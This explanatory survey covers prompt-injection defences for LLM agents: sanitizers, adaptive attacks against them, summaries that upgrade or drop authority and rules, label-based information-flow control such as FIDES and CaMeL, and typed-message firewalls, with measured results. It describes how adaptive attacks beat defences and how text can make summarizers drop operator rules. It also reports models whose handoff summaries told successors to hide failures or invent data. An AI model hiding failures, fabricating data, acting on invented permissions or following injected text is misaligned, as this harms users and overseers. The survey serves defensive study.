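PIGuard stopped every static attack but let through more than a quarter of the adaptive ones, so a static test alone can be misleading. Against PromptLocate, however, adaptive attacks succeeded less often than static ones, and the same was true of two of Google's methods against paraphrasing. The adaptive attack was also slightly weaker than the static one against an agent with no defence. Because adapting doesn't guarantee a stronger attack, a careful tester should run both kinds and report the higher success rate.

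CAD judges each sentence partly by how much it changes the meaning of the whole. An encoder, written φ, turns text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If q is the user's request, s the retrieved document and sⱼ one of its sentences, CAD gives a small classifier two things: φ(sⱼ), the sentence on its own, and

φ(q, s) − φ(q, s without sⱼ),

the difference the sentence makes in context. An order to send money should stand out in a request for restaurant reviews more than in a request to pay a bill.

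The team then trained CAD on reworded attacks as well as the originals. With a large enough share of reworded examples, they reduced adaptive attack success on AgentDojo to 0%, with what they call a modest loss of utility. This is encouraging, especially because ordinary paraphrases were enough for training. On tasks involving the software site GitHub, however, the same training greatly reduced utility and improved security only a little. CAD also has to keep or delete whole sentences, so if an attacker works an instruction into a sentence containing a price the agent needs, CAD must either let the instruction through or delete the price.

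### Does rewriting at least raise the attacker's costs?

Defenders' best reply is that no single measure has to be perfect. If rewriting makes attacks slower, more expensive and easier to notice, and other defences catch some of what gets through, the whole system may be safe enough. Shi and colleagues take this view and recommend protection at every level from the model to the hardware.

Rewriting does make attacks somewhat harder. It makes random strings nearly useless, which removes one method of attack. Against paraphrasing, Actor Critic needed 12,240 queries to find its best adaptive attack and still succeeded only 31.2% of the time.

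But raising an attacker's costs helps only if it makes the cheapest effective attack more expensive. TAP found its 95.2% attack on the paraphrasing defence with 1,080 queries, fewer than the 4,320 it used to reach 100% against Gemini with no defence. These counts vary a good deal from run to run, but there is no sign in them that paraphrasing made TAP need more queries. Against undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash, the team found highly successful attacks for less than $10. Even a hundred times that would be a small expense for a supplier seeking a large order.

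*MIRAGE* gives reason to doubt that keeping the defence secret would help more, even though an attacker who cannot query the system cannot adapt to it directly. Chen and colleagues developed their false documents on other models, without using the target, and the documents still worked. Those developed on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from 2025, succeeded 85.9% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash.

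The case for layering defenses is stronger, because a defense that looks almost useless by itself can still improve another. Google trained Gemini 2.5, released in 2025, to resist injected instructions, but TAP still succeeded against it 94.6% of the time in the calendar scenario. On Gemini 2.0, adding a warning after the untrusted text not to reveal private information had held TAP to 10.8%. With the same warning, TAP succeeded 6.2% of the time against the trained Gemini 2.5.

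The strongest defence in Google's tests left the attacker's text unchanged. It used a separate model, given only the user's request and the agent's proposed action, to judge whether the action plausibly followed from the request. No adaptive attack beat it more than 3% of the time. Paraphrasing could support this defence. The proposed action may contain words aimed at the judging model, so Shi and colleagues suggest paraphrasing the action before the model sees it.

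This defence works when the attacker wants something the user plainly did not ask for, such as changing an event when the user asked for a summary of the invitation. It would do little to protect the company with two agents, because the purchasing agent is supposed to buy from suppliers.

### Where the defences stand in late 2026

Security researchers now largely accept that a defence needs testing against attackers who know about it. Liu and colleagues cite *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, and the work behind AutoDojo as evidence that defences based on prompts or filters are fragile when attackers reword their instructions. The attacks have also become easier to produce. *PISmith* (2026) trains an attacking model through reinforcement learning, so the model learns from its successes and failures. Its targets include PromptArmor and DataFilter.

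The models themselves have improved, which may matter more than any sanitizer. In tests by Das and colleagues, 5.0% of attacks succeeded against Claude 3.7 Sonnet with no defence, not many more than against GPT-4o protected by CommandSans. Liu and colleagues write that leading models are increasingly good at telling injected instructions from legitimate content, but they expect many developers to use cheaper models, which remain vulnerable.

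Low attack success rates on newer models call for the same caution as low rates for sanitizers. Google collected 1,799 prompts containing attacks it had developed against Gemini 2.0. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time on that model and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated the new model's robustness if they had stopped there. In adaptive tests, the TAP attack succeeded 94.6% of the time in one scenario.

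Much of the recent evidence also comes from older models. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, the newest of which date from 2025. A sanitizer running on one of the best models of late 2026 might do considerably better than these results suggest, but an attacker can use the same models.

Some designers no longer rely on the sanitizer alone. *SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) combines a sanitizer made of fixed rules with a separate check on where the agent's actions go. Before the agent sends a payment or a message, a program checks the recipient and normally allows the action only if the user named that recipient or a trusted tool returned it in a dedicated field, such as the sender of an email. An account number that appears only in the text of a web page fails the check, however persuasive the page is. In exceptional cases, fixed rules or a separate model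 can still approve a recipient that failed.

No attack using AgentDojo's standard template redirected an action to the attacker with GPT-4o mini or two Qwen3 models. However, one of the sanitizer's rules checks for that template, so the result is weak evidence that the sanitizer works on its own. Attacks from *PISmith* succeeded less than 1% of the time on average, but Lim and colleagues replayed existing attacks instead of training new ones against their system.

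The design is the more important evidence, because as long as the attacker controls only free text, rewording it cannot turn the attacker's account into one that passes the lookup. None of the other sanitizers in this section offers a comparable guarantee. But the guarantee covers only where the payment goes. A supplier that is already an approved recipient could still win the order with a false delivery time, and the payment would go to a permitted account. The check also has to read each field before the software turns the tool's output into text for the model, while the source of each word is still clear.

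## What happens to the source of a claim when it is summarized?

Summaries often keep a claim but omit who made it. Suppose a supplier writes on its page that it is approved for orders of up to $20,000. The research agent might write "the supplier says it is approved" or just "it is approved". The second version is shorter and reads better, but the purchasing agent could reasonably take it as permission to order. Filtering out instructions would not prevent this because the page contains none, and the claim may even be true.

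The sanitizers described so far would probably miss this, because a supplier's approval status clearly belongs in a summary for a buyer.

### What a claim can justify

Source authority is what a statement can justify given who made it, which is separate from whether the statement is true. A supplier's claim that the finance department has approved it is a good reason to check with finance, but not to place the order, even if the claim is true, because the company wants that decision to rest on finance's word.

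Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, put this formally. Let ℓ be the label that a claim deserves because of its source, and Π(ℓ) the set of uses that the label permits. Let m be the summary's version of the claim, and Π̂(m) the set of uses that its wording implies. The summary has upgraded the claim if

Π̂(m) ⊄ Π(ℓ),

meaning that the wording implies at least one use that the source does not permit. For the supplier's claim, Π(ℓ) contains only "check with finance", while "it is approved" also implies "place the order". Zhan and colleagues use the term authority collapse for summarizing that erases the distinctions needed to prevent such an upgrade.

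Even a more capable purchasing agent can't recover a claim's lost source from the summary alone. If a summary turns finance's approval and the supplier's boast into the same sentence, the agent receives the same input in both cases, so it has no basis for ordering in one and refusing in the other.

### The same claim from two sources

Zhan and colleagues built AuthMem-Bench, a set of 350 pairs of customer service conversations, to measure how often this happens. The two conversations in a pair contain the same claim and differ only in who makes it. In one pair, for example, a customer asks about a cancellation policy. In the first conversation, the customer mentions living in a city called Asterhaven. In the second, the customer never mentions a city, but the policy lookup result includes a third party's report that the customer lives there. A model then writes notes for future conversations.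 Only the first conversation should let an agent later fill in Asterhaven as the customer's home without asking.

The researchers tested seven sets of note-writing instructions, five of them adapted from existing memory products, with each of seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, the notes upgraded at least some claims. The other combination scored perfectly only because it left out every claim that lacked authority.

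On average, the notes kept 26.0% of the claims that lacked authority. They upgraded 17.8% of all such claims, so about two-thirds of the claims they kept had lost the qualification that limited their use. The upgrade rate varied widely between models. It was 5.2% for GPT-5.5 and 30.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but much of GPT-5.5's low rate came from omission, since it kept only 11.2% of the claims.

The type of claim also affected whether the notes preserved its origin. Notes that kept an outsider's suggestion about what the customer might like usually included its source, and presented it as the customer's own preference only 20.7% of the time. Notes that kept a procedure from an outside document presented it as a standing rule 85.5% of the time. This may be because a procedure already sounds like a rule, while a suggestion is still recognizable as one after rewording.

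The purchasing agent cannot safely rely on the research agent to omit suppliers' claims, because a research agent is supposed to report them. In a further test, the researchers marked the claim and told the model to include it. Upgrades rose from 21.6% to 55.8% with the same basic instructions.

They then told the model to also preserve who said what and whether the user had endorsed it. Upgrades fell to 9.9%, with almost no loss of content. This is a large improvement for a few sentences of instructions, but it depended heavily on the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had upgraded the most claims under the ordinary instructions, now upgraded only 0.6%, while GPT-5.4 mini still upgraded 29.7%.

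Naming a claim's source in the summary helps, but the next agent may still disregard it. When the researchers gave seven models a note that named the claim's real source, the models still took the unauthorized action in 40.5% of cases, compared with 50.3% when the note omitted the source. The purchasing agent may well place the order even if the summary includes the words "the supplier says."

### Permissions that nobody gave

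Ordinary record-keeping can have the same effect even when nobody is trying to deceive the agent. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) gives an example from purchasing. A manager lets a buyer order lunches and coffee from a caterer, up to $6,000, then narrows the permission to lunches. Later, an entry in the company's accounting system lists the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". The entry only describes the caterer, but the model keeping the agent's notes adds refreshments to the permission, and the agent then orders $6,000 worth of them.

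In their tests, this kind of error was rare when a model wrote its notes once from the full history. It was common when the model updated its notes bit by bit without seeing the earlier history again, which is how agents that hand over one summary after another work. With free-text notes, the share of unauthorized requests that the agent carried out rose from 1.3% with the first method to 14.9% with the second.

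Cerruti and colleagues also confirmed that the notes caused the unauthorized actions. When notes with fixed fields contained a false permission, the agent acted on it in 99.0% of trials. When the researchers corrected the notes and changed nothing else, the agent took the unauthorized action in one of 390 trials. Replacing the acting model made little difference. Training the agent to be more obedient would not have helped, because it was already following its notes.

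*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026), described below, similarly found that the summarizer mattered more than the agent that read the summary. Both results suggest that the company with two agents should worry more about the research agent's model than the purchasing agent's.

The evidence from handoff summaries is weaker. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, studied them with no attacker present. Small open models carried out synthetic office tasks, and a ledger recorded which actions needed approval. Chu looked for statements about permissions that contradicted the ledger.

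On fresh tasks, two AI readers confirmed an invented restriction in 1.2% of Qwen3-8B's summaries and 2.4% of gpt-oss-20b's, and an invented permission in 0.1% and 1.3%. The true rates may be higher, because the readers saw only summaries that a simple program had flagged. Chu traced 42 summaries with an invented permission. In 18, the permission came from an approval that someone had withdrawn, and in another 21 it came from a remark by someone with no power to approve anything.

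Chu then tested whether these unsupported sentences changed what the next instance did. For each test, Chu restored the task to the moment of the handoff and ran the next instance eight times, four with the original summary and four with the unsupported sentences replaced by neutral filler.

Chu's main test, specified in advance, concerned invented restrictions and showed no clear effect. The next instance asked for confirmation in 126 of 148 runs with the original summaries and 119 of 148 with the edited ones (p = 0.58, so chance could easily explain the difference). In a follow-up on new tasks, the count fell from 121 to 106 of 156 runs (p = 0.027). Chu does not count this as a replication, because Chu planned the follow-up only after seeing the first result and the drop came mostly from one model.

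Invented permissions seemed to matter more. Replacing them with filler cut unauthorized actions from 24 to 7 of 120 runs, and instances that received the full history instead of a summary took no unauthorized actions. But Chu decided to pool those runs after seeing the main result, and a later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 of 48 runs. False approvals plausibly lead to unauthorized actions, and experiments by Cerruti and colleagues support this, but Chu's evidence is tentative.

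Chu's best-supported result is a way to prevent invented restrictions. Chu replaced a vague sentence in the system prompt, "Some actions need approval," with one explaining that only the rules or the user's request could create such a requirement. The share of summaries with invented restrictions fell from 5.0% to 1.8% on the tasks Chu had used for development, and from 1.8% to 0.3% on new ones. Chu had specified both tests in advance. Agents still asked for the approvals that the ledger required about as often as before. But the new sentence was accurate in these tasks because someone had written down every requirement. In a company with unwritten rules, the same sentence might stop an agent from asking for approval when it should.

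These were small models, but larger ones have made similar errors. Chu cites an OpenAI report on summaries that OpenAI's models wrote during training, in which one instance followed restrictions that its predecessor had invented. Another OpenAI report describes summaries with instructions for the next instance to hide failures or make up missing data. OpenAI flagged 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of another's for such instructions, and says better grading during training lowered the rate in later runs.

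### Rules that disappear

A summary can also drop a rule that should limit the agent. The purchasing agent might start with an instruction never to spend more than $100 without asking. After many pages of product details, that instruction is old and has little to do with the current step, so a summary that focuses on progress may leave it out.

Chen tested this with seven models and nine rules, including a spending limit and a ban on emailing outsiders. No model broke a rule while the rule was in view. After one round of summarizing, the models broke the rules in 30% of runs. The violation rate was 0% when the summary kept the rule and 38% when the summary dropped it.

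Violations of rules specific to one organization rose most, by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 for general safety norms such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Models learn to follow general norms in training, but they can get a company's spending limit only from the text they are given. A safety test that covers only general norms could therefore miss most of the increase in violations.

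In a smaller test, Chen swapped the summarizer and the acting agent among three models. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs when working from its own summaries and in 53% when working from DeepSeek's. Chen also tested documents containing text designed to make the summarizer drop the rule. With the most effective text for each model, violations reached 65% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 85% for GLM-5.1 and 100% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A supplier could therefore benefit by getting the summarizer to leave out the company's words, even if it adds none of the supplier's.

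Chen proposes storing the rules separately and restoring them word for word after every summary. This used about 47 tokens and returned violations to 0% in the main tests. But violations rose to 17% when recent text impersonated the operator and claimed that the rules had changed. Adding a note that only the operator could change the rules reduced violations only to 10%. An attacker can imitate the operator's authority as long as that authority is expressed as text. Chen concludes that the operator needs a separate channel that an attacker cannot forge with text.

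### Labels that travel outside the text

A long-standing way to provide such a channel in computer security is to store a label beside each piece of data and have software, not the data's author, set the label.

Kenneth Biba of the MITRE Corporation worked out rules for such labels in the 1970s. In Biba's integrity model, every program and every piece of data has a level of trustworthiness. Under the strict version, a program may not read data less trustworthy than itself or change data more trustworthy than itself, so the purchasing agent could not read a supplier's claims at all. A looser version lets a program read anything, but lowers the program's level to that of the least trustworthy data it has read. The purchasing agent could then read the supplier's page, but could not spend money afterwards.

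Governments already apply classification markings to summaries, although these markings protect secrecy rather than integrity. In the United States, someone who paraphrases a classified paragraph must carry its marking over to the new text, because the marking applies to the information, however it is worded. Most agents follow no equivalent rule when they summarize claims from untrusted sources.

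Zhan and colleagues tested a system in which one model wrote notes on a conversation and a second model then identified the original message that best supported each note. A program labeled each note according to who had sent that message. Notes traced to the user could justify an action, but those traced to a tool could do so only with the user's approval. The software stored the labels with the notes and showed them to the acting agent.

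With labels, unauthorized actions fell from 59 of 350 cases (16.9%) to none, and the agent completed about as many legitimate tasks (140, compared with 139 without labels). The true rate of unauthorized actions may still be above zero, because the cases came from only 50 underlying conversations and the researchers' confidence interval extends to 7.1%.

A separate test compared labels with other ways of warning the agent. The researchers supplied correctly labeled notes themselves and averaged the results over seven models.

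| What the acting agent saw | Unauthorized actions taken | Legitimate actions taken |
|---|---|---|
| Claim with no source | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| Source named in the wording | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| Claim with a general warning that memory may be unreliable | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| Claim with a correct label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| Source named in the wording, plus a correct label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

The general warning made agents more reluctant to act at all, whereas the labels mostly stopped actions that should have been stopped. But a label works only if the agent follows it, and GPT-5.4 mini took the unauthorized action in 33.1% of cases even when a correct label ruled it out.

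### Letting a program enforce the labels

Information-flow control removes this dependence on the agent's judgement. Software tracks the labels as data moves through the system and checks them before the agent acts. *Flowsh* (2026) gives the basic rule for integrity, which is to permit an action only if the model's decision to take it rests entirely on trusted inputs.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built an agent called FIDES on this principle at Microsoft. FIDES handles untrusted text in four steps:

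1. Software labels the output of each tool as trusted or untrusted.
2. If the output is less trusted than what the model has read so far, the software stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
3. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, or have a separate model with no tools summarize it into a new variable, which is also untrusted.
4. Before any consequential action, a program checks the labels and blocks the action if they break the policy.

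The purchasing agent could use this to send a human buyer a summary of the supplier's page without reading the page. If the agent opens the variable and reads the summary, everything it does next counts as untrusted, as in Biba's looser version, and the program blocks the payment. The label comes from the page, so the payment is blocked whether the summary is worded "the supplier says it is approved" or "it is approved". CaMeL, a related system, also keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the actions.

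With these checks in place, Costa and colleagues found no attack on the AgentDojo benchmark that genuinely succeeded. They had labelled as untrusted every field that the benchmark's attacks targeted, so the test assumed nearly perfect labels. After inspecting the successes that the benchmark recorded, they also excluded some, including attacks that altered a text without changing what the agent did. Such an attack would be enough for a supplier who wants a flattering summary.

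The checks also blocked a lot of legitimate work. The table gives the share of tasks completed with no attack, using GPT-4o.

| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding text in variables recovered some of the loss in every domain except travel, where the policy already allowed most actions and GPT-4o had trouble using variables. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES's score on travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%, so current models would probably do better still. But many of the banking tasks failed by design, because they told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent.

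### When one summary mixes sources

A summary usually draws on several sources, and the labels have to combine somehow. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) gives the standard rule. If z derives from x and y, its label is

ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y),

where ⊔, called the join, gives the more restrictive of the two labels when one is trusted and the other is not. One untrusted sentence therefore makes the whole summary untrusted. Suppose a summary draws on 20 items, and each independently has a 95% chance of being trusted. The chance that the summary is trusted is

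0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

The rule is safe, but it can make a summary useless. When Zhan and colleagues gave every note the strictest label found anywhere in the conversation, their agent took no unauthorized actions in 350 cases, but it took no legitimate actions either.

Labelling each sentence separately would preserve more detail about where claims came from, but it would require tracking which sources each sentence depends on. A language model processes all its input together, so any part of the input may have influenced any part of the output. FIDES therefore gives all of a model's output the combined label of all its input. Costa and colleagues mention a more permissive method, which identifies the inputs that influenced an answer and regenerates the answer from only those.

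Zhan and colleagues' labelling step is another attempt at this. Its labels matched a reference model's on 98.7% of 4,453 notes, but it gave 26 notes more authority than they deserved. An attacker might be able to increase that number by writing claims that resemble something the user said, but they did not test attacks on the labelling model.

Filtering notes by their sources can also remove good information. Cerruti and colleagues deleted every permission that cited any source without the authority to grant it. Unauthorized actions fell from 23.5% to 7.3%, but legitimate ones fell from 93.1% to 53.2%, partly because many valid permissions also cited a colleague who couldn't grant them. Some false permissions survived because they cited the right manager but misstated what the manager had allowed.

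A company can avoid much of this by keeping sources separate. The research agent could summarize each supplier's page on its own, and the purchasing agent's software could look up approvals directly in finance's records. A supplier's claim to be approved would then have no effect, however the summary worded it. This works for approvals because the company keeps its own record of them. It has no record of next month's delivery times, so the purchasing agent must either rely on the supplier's untrusted claim or leave the decision to a person.

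## Can agents' messages be reduced to a form a program can check?

They can, if someone can list in advance the facts that the receiving agent needs. The research agent would fill in a form, with fields such as price and delivery time, instead of writing a summary, and a simple program would reject any entry that the form doesn't allow. A message made only of fields whose permitted values are fixed in advance is called a typed message. It leaves the supplier nowhere to put an instruction, which sanitizers that write free text can't guarantee. But the supplier can still lie about the delivery time, and the purchasing agent receives only the information that the form has fields for.

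### From sentences to fields

Abdelnabi and colleagues built a system of this kind, the Language Converter Firewall, for personal assistants that negotiate with service providers' agents over travel, property and insurance. Each of these domains has a specification, which lists the permitted fields and what each may contain:

- a choice from a fixed list, such as "hotel", "resort" or "villa"
- a number, a date or a yes-or-no answer, sometimes within a range, such as a star rating from 1 to 5
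- a fixed combination of these, such as a start date and an end date
- a name, such as that of a hotel or an airline, because nobody could list them all

There is no field for general messages or requests. Every incoming message goes through three steps:

1. A language model reads the message and fills in the fields. An ordinary program would struggle with this step, because there are so many ways to write a price or a date.
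2. A program that uses no language model checks the result. It drops every field that is not in the specification and every value that the field does not permit.
3. The program replaces each name with a neutral identifier, such as hotel_1. It keeps a private list of the real names and restores them in the assistant's replies.

The third step is necessary because a name field could otherwise contain any text. With this step, the assistant would receive only hotel_3 even if the hotel's name were a command.

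Checking a message's structure is much weaker protection if free text can still get through. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* tested a sanitizer that compared tool outputs with an expected structure, used a classifier to look for instructions and limited the length. It reduced the success rate of indirect injections from 43% to 9.5%, but it still relied on the classifier to recognize instructions, whereas the Language Converter Firewall leaves no free text to classify.

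### The supplier's page, converted

Suppose the company puts a converter and a verifier between the supplier's page and the purchasing agent. The specification has fields for the supplier, product, price, currency, minimum order and delivery time.

| On the supplier's page | What the purchasing agent receives |
|---|---|
| The supplier's name | supplier: supplier_1 |
| Steel brackets at $4.20 each | product: bracket; unit_price: 4.20; currency: USD |
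| A minimum order of 500 | minimum_order: 500 |
| Delivery in three days, when the truth is three weeks | delivery_days: 3 |
| A claim that the finance department has approved the supplier | Nothing |
| An instruction to order without asking for other quotes | Nothing |
| A warning that the price will rise on Friday | Nothing |
| A note that the brackets rust outdoors | Nothing |

No field can hold the instruction or the claim of approval, so both disappear however the supplier words them. The warning about Friday disappears too, whether it is a sales tactic or true.

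Without the note about rust, the company may buy 500 useless brackets if it wants them for an outdoor fence. A designer could add a yes-or-no field for outdoor use, but only after realizing that somebody might need it. The purchasing agent also can't consider the supplier's reputation, because the label supplier_1 doesn't identify the supplier.

The false delivery time gets through intact, as it would through a guard's date check.

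### Why the converter does not have to be honest

The converter reads the supplier's page, so an instruction on the page could take control of it. The verifier limits the damage, as it does in guards that transform a file and then verify it. Even then, the purchasing agent receives only messages that the specification permits, which an uncompromised converter could also have sent.

The converter can still choose the worst message in M. It might report a price of $2.10 instead of $4.20, or leave out the minimum order, and the purchasing agent would then reach the wrong answer even if it compared the offers sensibly. If the converter handles several suppliers' pages together, one supplier could use it to raise the price reported for a rival, so the company should convert each page separately.

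M can also contain questions. In an example from Abdelnabi and colleagues, a travel agent asks where the customer works and how much the customer usually spends. The specification has no field for requesting an employer's name, so the verifier drops the first question. But it does have a yes-or-no field for whether the travel agent needs the budget confirmed, so the second goes through. Every field a designer adds gives outsiders one more thing to ask or assert.

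The supplier can lie without taking control of the converter, because a converter that works correctly will still copy a false delivery time. Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge that the firewall may make fraud harder to spot, since removing the sales talk from an offer leaves the assistant fewer clues that something is wrong. They reply that an assistant could use those clues only if it could read persuasive text without being persuaded by it. They also point out that fraud predates AI, and that markets already deal with it through reputations, legal liability and checks by trading platforms.

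They suggest comparing figures with a trusted source and flagging implausible ones, such as €30 a night for a five-star hotel in central Paris. The company could compare the promised delivery time with the supplier's past deliveries. The program that keeps the list of real names could look up those deliveries without revealing the supplier's name to the purchasing agent.

### Tests against persuasive sellers

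*ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) introduced the tests that Abdelnabi and colleagues used. An assistant plans a trip, a home purchase or an insurance package for one of 12 fictional users. It negotiates over several turns with a provider's agent, which has a database of 158 to 184 options and may have a hidden goal. Of the 864 attacks, 611 are meant to obtain private information and 253 are meant to manipulate what the assistant does.

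About 61% of the manipulation attacks are attempts to sell the user something unsuitable or unnecessary. The rest are attempts to make the assistant cancel existing plans or send harmful emails. GPT-5 judges whether an attack succeeded by comparing the final plan or the record of tool calls with the attacker's goal. The researchers also measure coverage, the share of required parts the plan includes, and rate how well the chosen options suit the user.

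With GPT-5 as the travel assistant, manipulation attacks succeeded 55.3% of the time with no firewall and 1.1% of the time with language conversion alone. Coverage barely changed, from 95.4% to 94.5%, and the average rating of the chosen options rose from 7.7 to 8.3. The higher rating is plausible, since an assistant that resists sales pressure should choose better options.

In one of the property conversations, for example, the seller's agent offered a $485,000 home to a user with a budget of $450,000, and added talk of rising prices and rival buyers. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted when it read the full message, but when it received only the price and features, it replied that the home was too expensive and asked for others. The full message had also included the price, so the sales talk apparently led the model to accept anyway.

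Converting messages to a structured format also protected private information. The success rate of attacks on it fell from 88.5% to 20.7%, partly because the format has no field for requesting something like the user's prescriptions.

For the other domains, Abdelnabi and colleagues report results only with a second firewall, which removes unnecessary detail from the user's personal data. The table gives averages across travel, property and insurance.

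| Assistant | Manipulation attacks that succeeded, without → with both firewalls | Coverage, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60.4% → 3.4% | 96.5% → 95.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.9% → 1.0% | 80.9% → 89.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.7% → 4.2% | 96.0% → 99.0% |

Some of this improvement may come from the second firewall, which by itself reduced manipulation of GPT-5 on travel tasks to 30.8%. Using both firewalls on those tasks reduced it to 3.3%. This is slightly worse than conversion alone, but the difference is about two attacks and is probably due to chance.

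These are strong results, but the test suits the method. The providers' options are mostly prices, ratings and short descriptions, which fit easily into fields, and the specifications came from conversations in the same benchmark. The utility figures come from conversations that included an attack, so they don't show how much conversion reduces utility when everyone is honest. Most importantly, Abdelnabi and colleagues exclude false values from the threats they consider. The 1.1% therefore measures protection against persuasion and instructions, and an attacker who invented a low price might do much better.

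### The attacks that still worked

Abdelnabi and colleagues examined every manipulation attack that succeeded despite both firewalls. In about three-quarters of them, mostly in insurance, the provider offered a real product that the user did not need. The offer contained no pressure or false information, and all its fields were valid. The verifier cannot distinguish a suitable add-on from an unsuitable one, so the assistant has to judge this from what the user wants.

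In the remaining quarter, the assistant made the mistake on its own. One user asked it to tell a manager about some days of absence, and it also sent details of the holiday. The benchmark counts this as a successful attack because the attacker wanted the same outcome, but no filter on incoming messages could have prevented it.

### Text that the agent handles but never reads

A company may need its agent to handle text that does not fit into fields. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed letting the agent move such text without reading it. In this pattern, a privileged model takes the user's requests and can call tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes material between them.

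The controller keeps untrusted text in variables and shows the privileged model only the variables' names, as Microsoft's FIDES later did. The privileged model can therefore have an email summarized and the summary shown to the user without reading either.

Willison warned against giving the quarantined model's output to the privileged model as ordinary text. He made an exception for cases where the quarantined model only chooses from a fixed set of categories, because a program can check the choice before passing it on.

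Willison published no measurements. He called the solution "pretty bad" and expected it to make assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. A single programming mistake that let untrusted text reach the privileged model could also undo all the protection.

An attacker who controls the quarantined model can also redirect a legitimate payment. Suppose the company asks its agent to pay an invoice. The privileged model plans the payment and gets the invoice's account number from the quarantined model, but the attacker can substitute a different number. The money then goes to the attacker, even though the privileged model has done only what the company asked.

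Google DeepMind designed CaMeL to fix this. The privileged model first turns the user's request into a short program (Willison, 2025, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*). A special interpreter then runs the program. Much like FIDES, it tracks where every value came from and checks this against a policy before each action. An account number taken from an invoice would count as untrusted, so the interpreter could refuse the payment or ask the user, unless the account was already on an approved list.

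CaMeL thus guarantees that outside text cannot add steps to the program, and its policies limit what each value may do. But somebody has to write and maintain those policies, and users who get too many approval requests may start approving them all. The guarantee also depends on tracking where text came from. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Devil is in the Context* that a malicious rule saved to an agent's memory may return in a later session as trusted guidance. A memory that stored only checked fields could not hold such a rule.

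Bhagwatkar and colleagues quote CaMeL's published result on AgentDojo, the set of simulated office tasks, where it completed 53.6% of tasks with GPT-4o and no attack succeeded. In their own runs, an undefended agent completed 83.0%. They could not fully reproduce CaMeL's results, so the gap of about 29 points is only a rough estimate of how much CaMeL reduces task completion.

### Numbers, yes-or-no answers and short lists

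*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) lets the privileged agent learn more than the dual-model pattern usually does. The quarantined agent may send it whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no answers and choices from a list that the designer has vetted. One message can contain several of these, up to a length limit. Ordinary text may cross only inside a variable that the privileged agent cannot read.

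They built three agents this way. The first shops online, where a hostile reviewer may try to stop it from buying a particular product. The quarantined agent reads each review and gives it two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for relevance. The privileged agent sees the median of each score and the number of reviews. Using the median adds protection beyond the data types, since one hostile review among many can hardly move it.

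The second agent arranges meetings by email. The quarantined agent turns the other person's replies into a list of proposed time slots, so a message asking for the user's private calendar entries has no effect.

The third agent fixes bugs in software, which is much harder to reduce to fields. It works as follows:

1. A quarantined agent reads the bug report, explores the code and returns a type of bug from a fixed list, the likely size of the repair, and the numbers of the relevant files and lines.
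2. A planner that has not seen the report studies a clean copy of the code and writes three repair plans in ordinary language.
3. A quarantined judge, which has seen the report, compares the plans and returns only the number of the best one.
4. The privileged agent carries out that plan.

An attacker who took control of the judge could make it choose the worst of the three plans, but could not add text to that plan. The plans can be free text because their author never saw the attacker's words.

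Without the defense, injected instructions succeeded in 31.7% of cases against the shopping agent, 63.0% against the calendar agent and 98.9% against the bug fixer. The defense reduced all three rates to 0%. Jacob and colleagues used fixed attacks, but these fields would leave no more room for a stronger instruction than for a weak one. They state that the method does not prevent deception, so a false bug report could still send the agent to the wrong part of the code.

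The designs compare as follows. The tasks differ too much for the completion figures to rank them.

| Design | What outside text can become before it reaches the acting agent | What the design guarantees | Tasks completed, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language Converter Firewall | Valid fields and neutral identifiers | The agent reads none of the outsider's wording | Travel, under attack: 95.4% → 94.5% of required parts |
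| Dual-model pattern | The name of a variable, or a category from a fixed list | The agent reads none of the outsider's wording | No figures |
| CaMeL | Nothing; the model that plans sees only the user's request | Outsiders cannot add steps, and policies limit where values go | AgentDojo: 83.0% → 53.6%, from different teams' runs |
| Restricted data types | Numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a list | The agent reads none of the outsider's wording | Shopping: 21.8% → 22.4%; calendar: 90% → 91%; bug fixing: 68.3% → 45.0% |

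### Work that does not fit a form

The main objection to using a form is that nobody can list in advance everything that matters in open-ended work. Abdelnabi and colleagues largely agree, saying that restricting language is impossible for something like a general search assistant, which has to read whatever it finds. In creative work or programming, many of the fields would have to contain free text. Replacing that text with identifiers would keep the agent safe, but might hide what it needs to know. They leave open where the boundary lies between work that fits a form and work that doesn't.

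The bug-fixing results support the objection. The agent fixed about a third fewer bugs when the messages were restricted, even though it ran on GPT-5.2, a far more capable model than the GPT-4o used for shopping and scheduling. Jacob and colleagues attribute the drop to real bug reports containing explanations that file and line numbers cannot convey. They also needed considerable testing to find a set of fields that worked this well.

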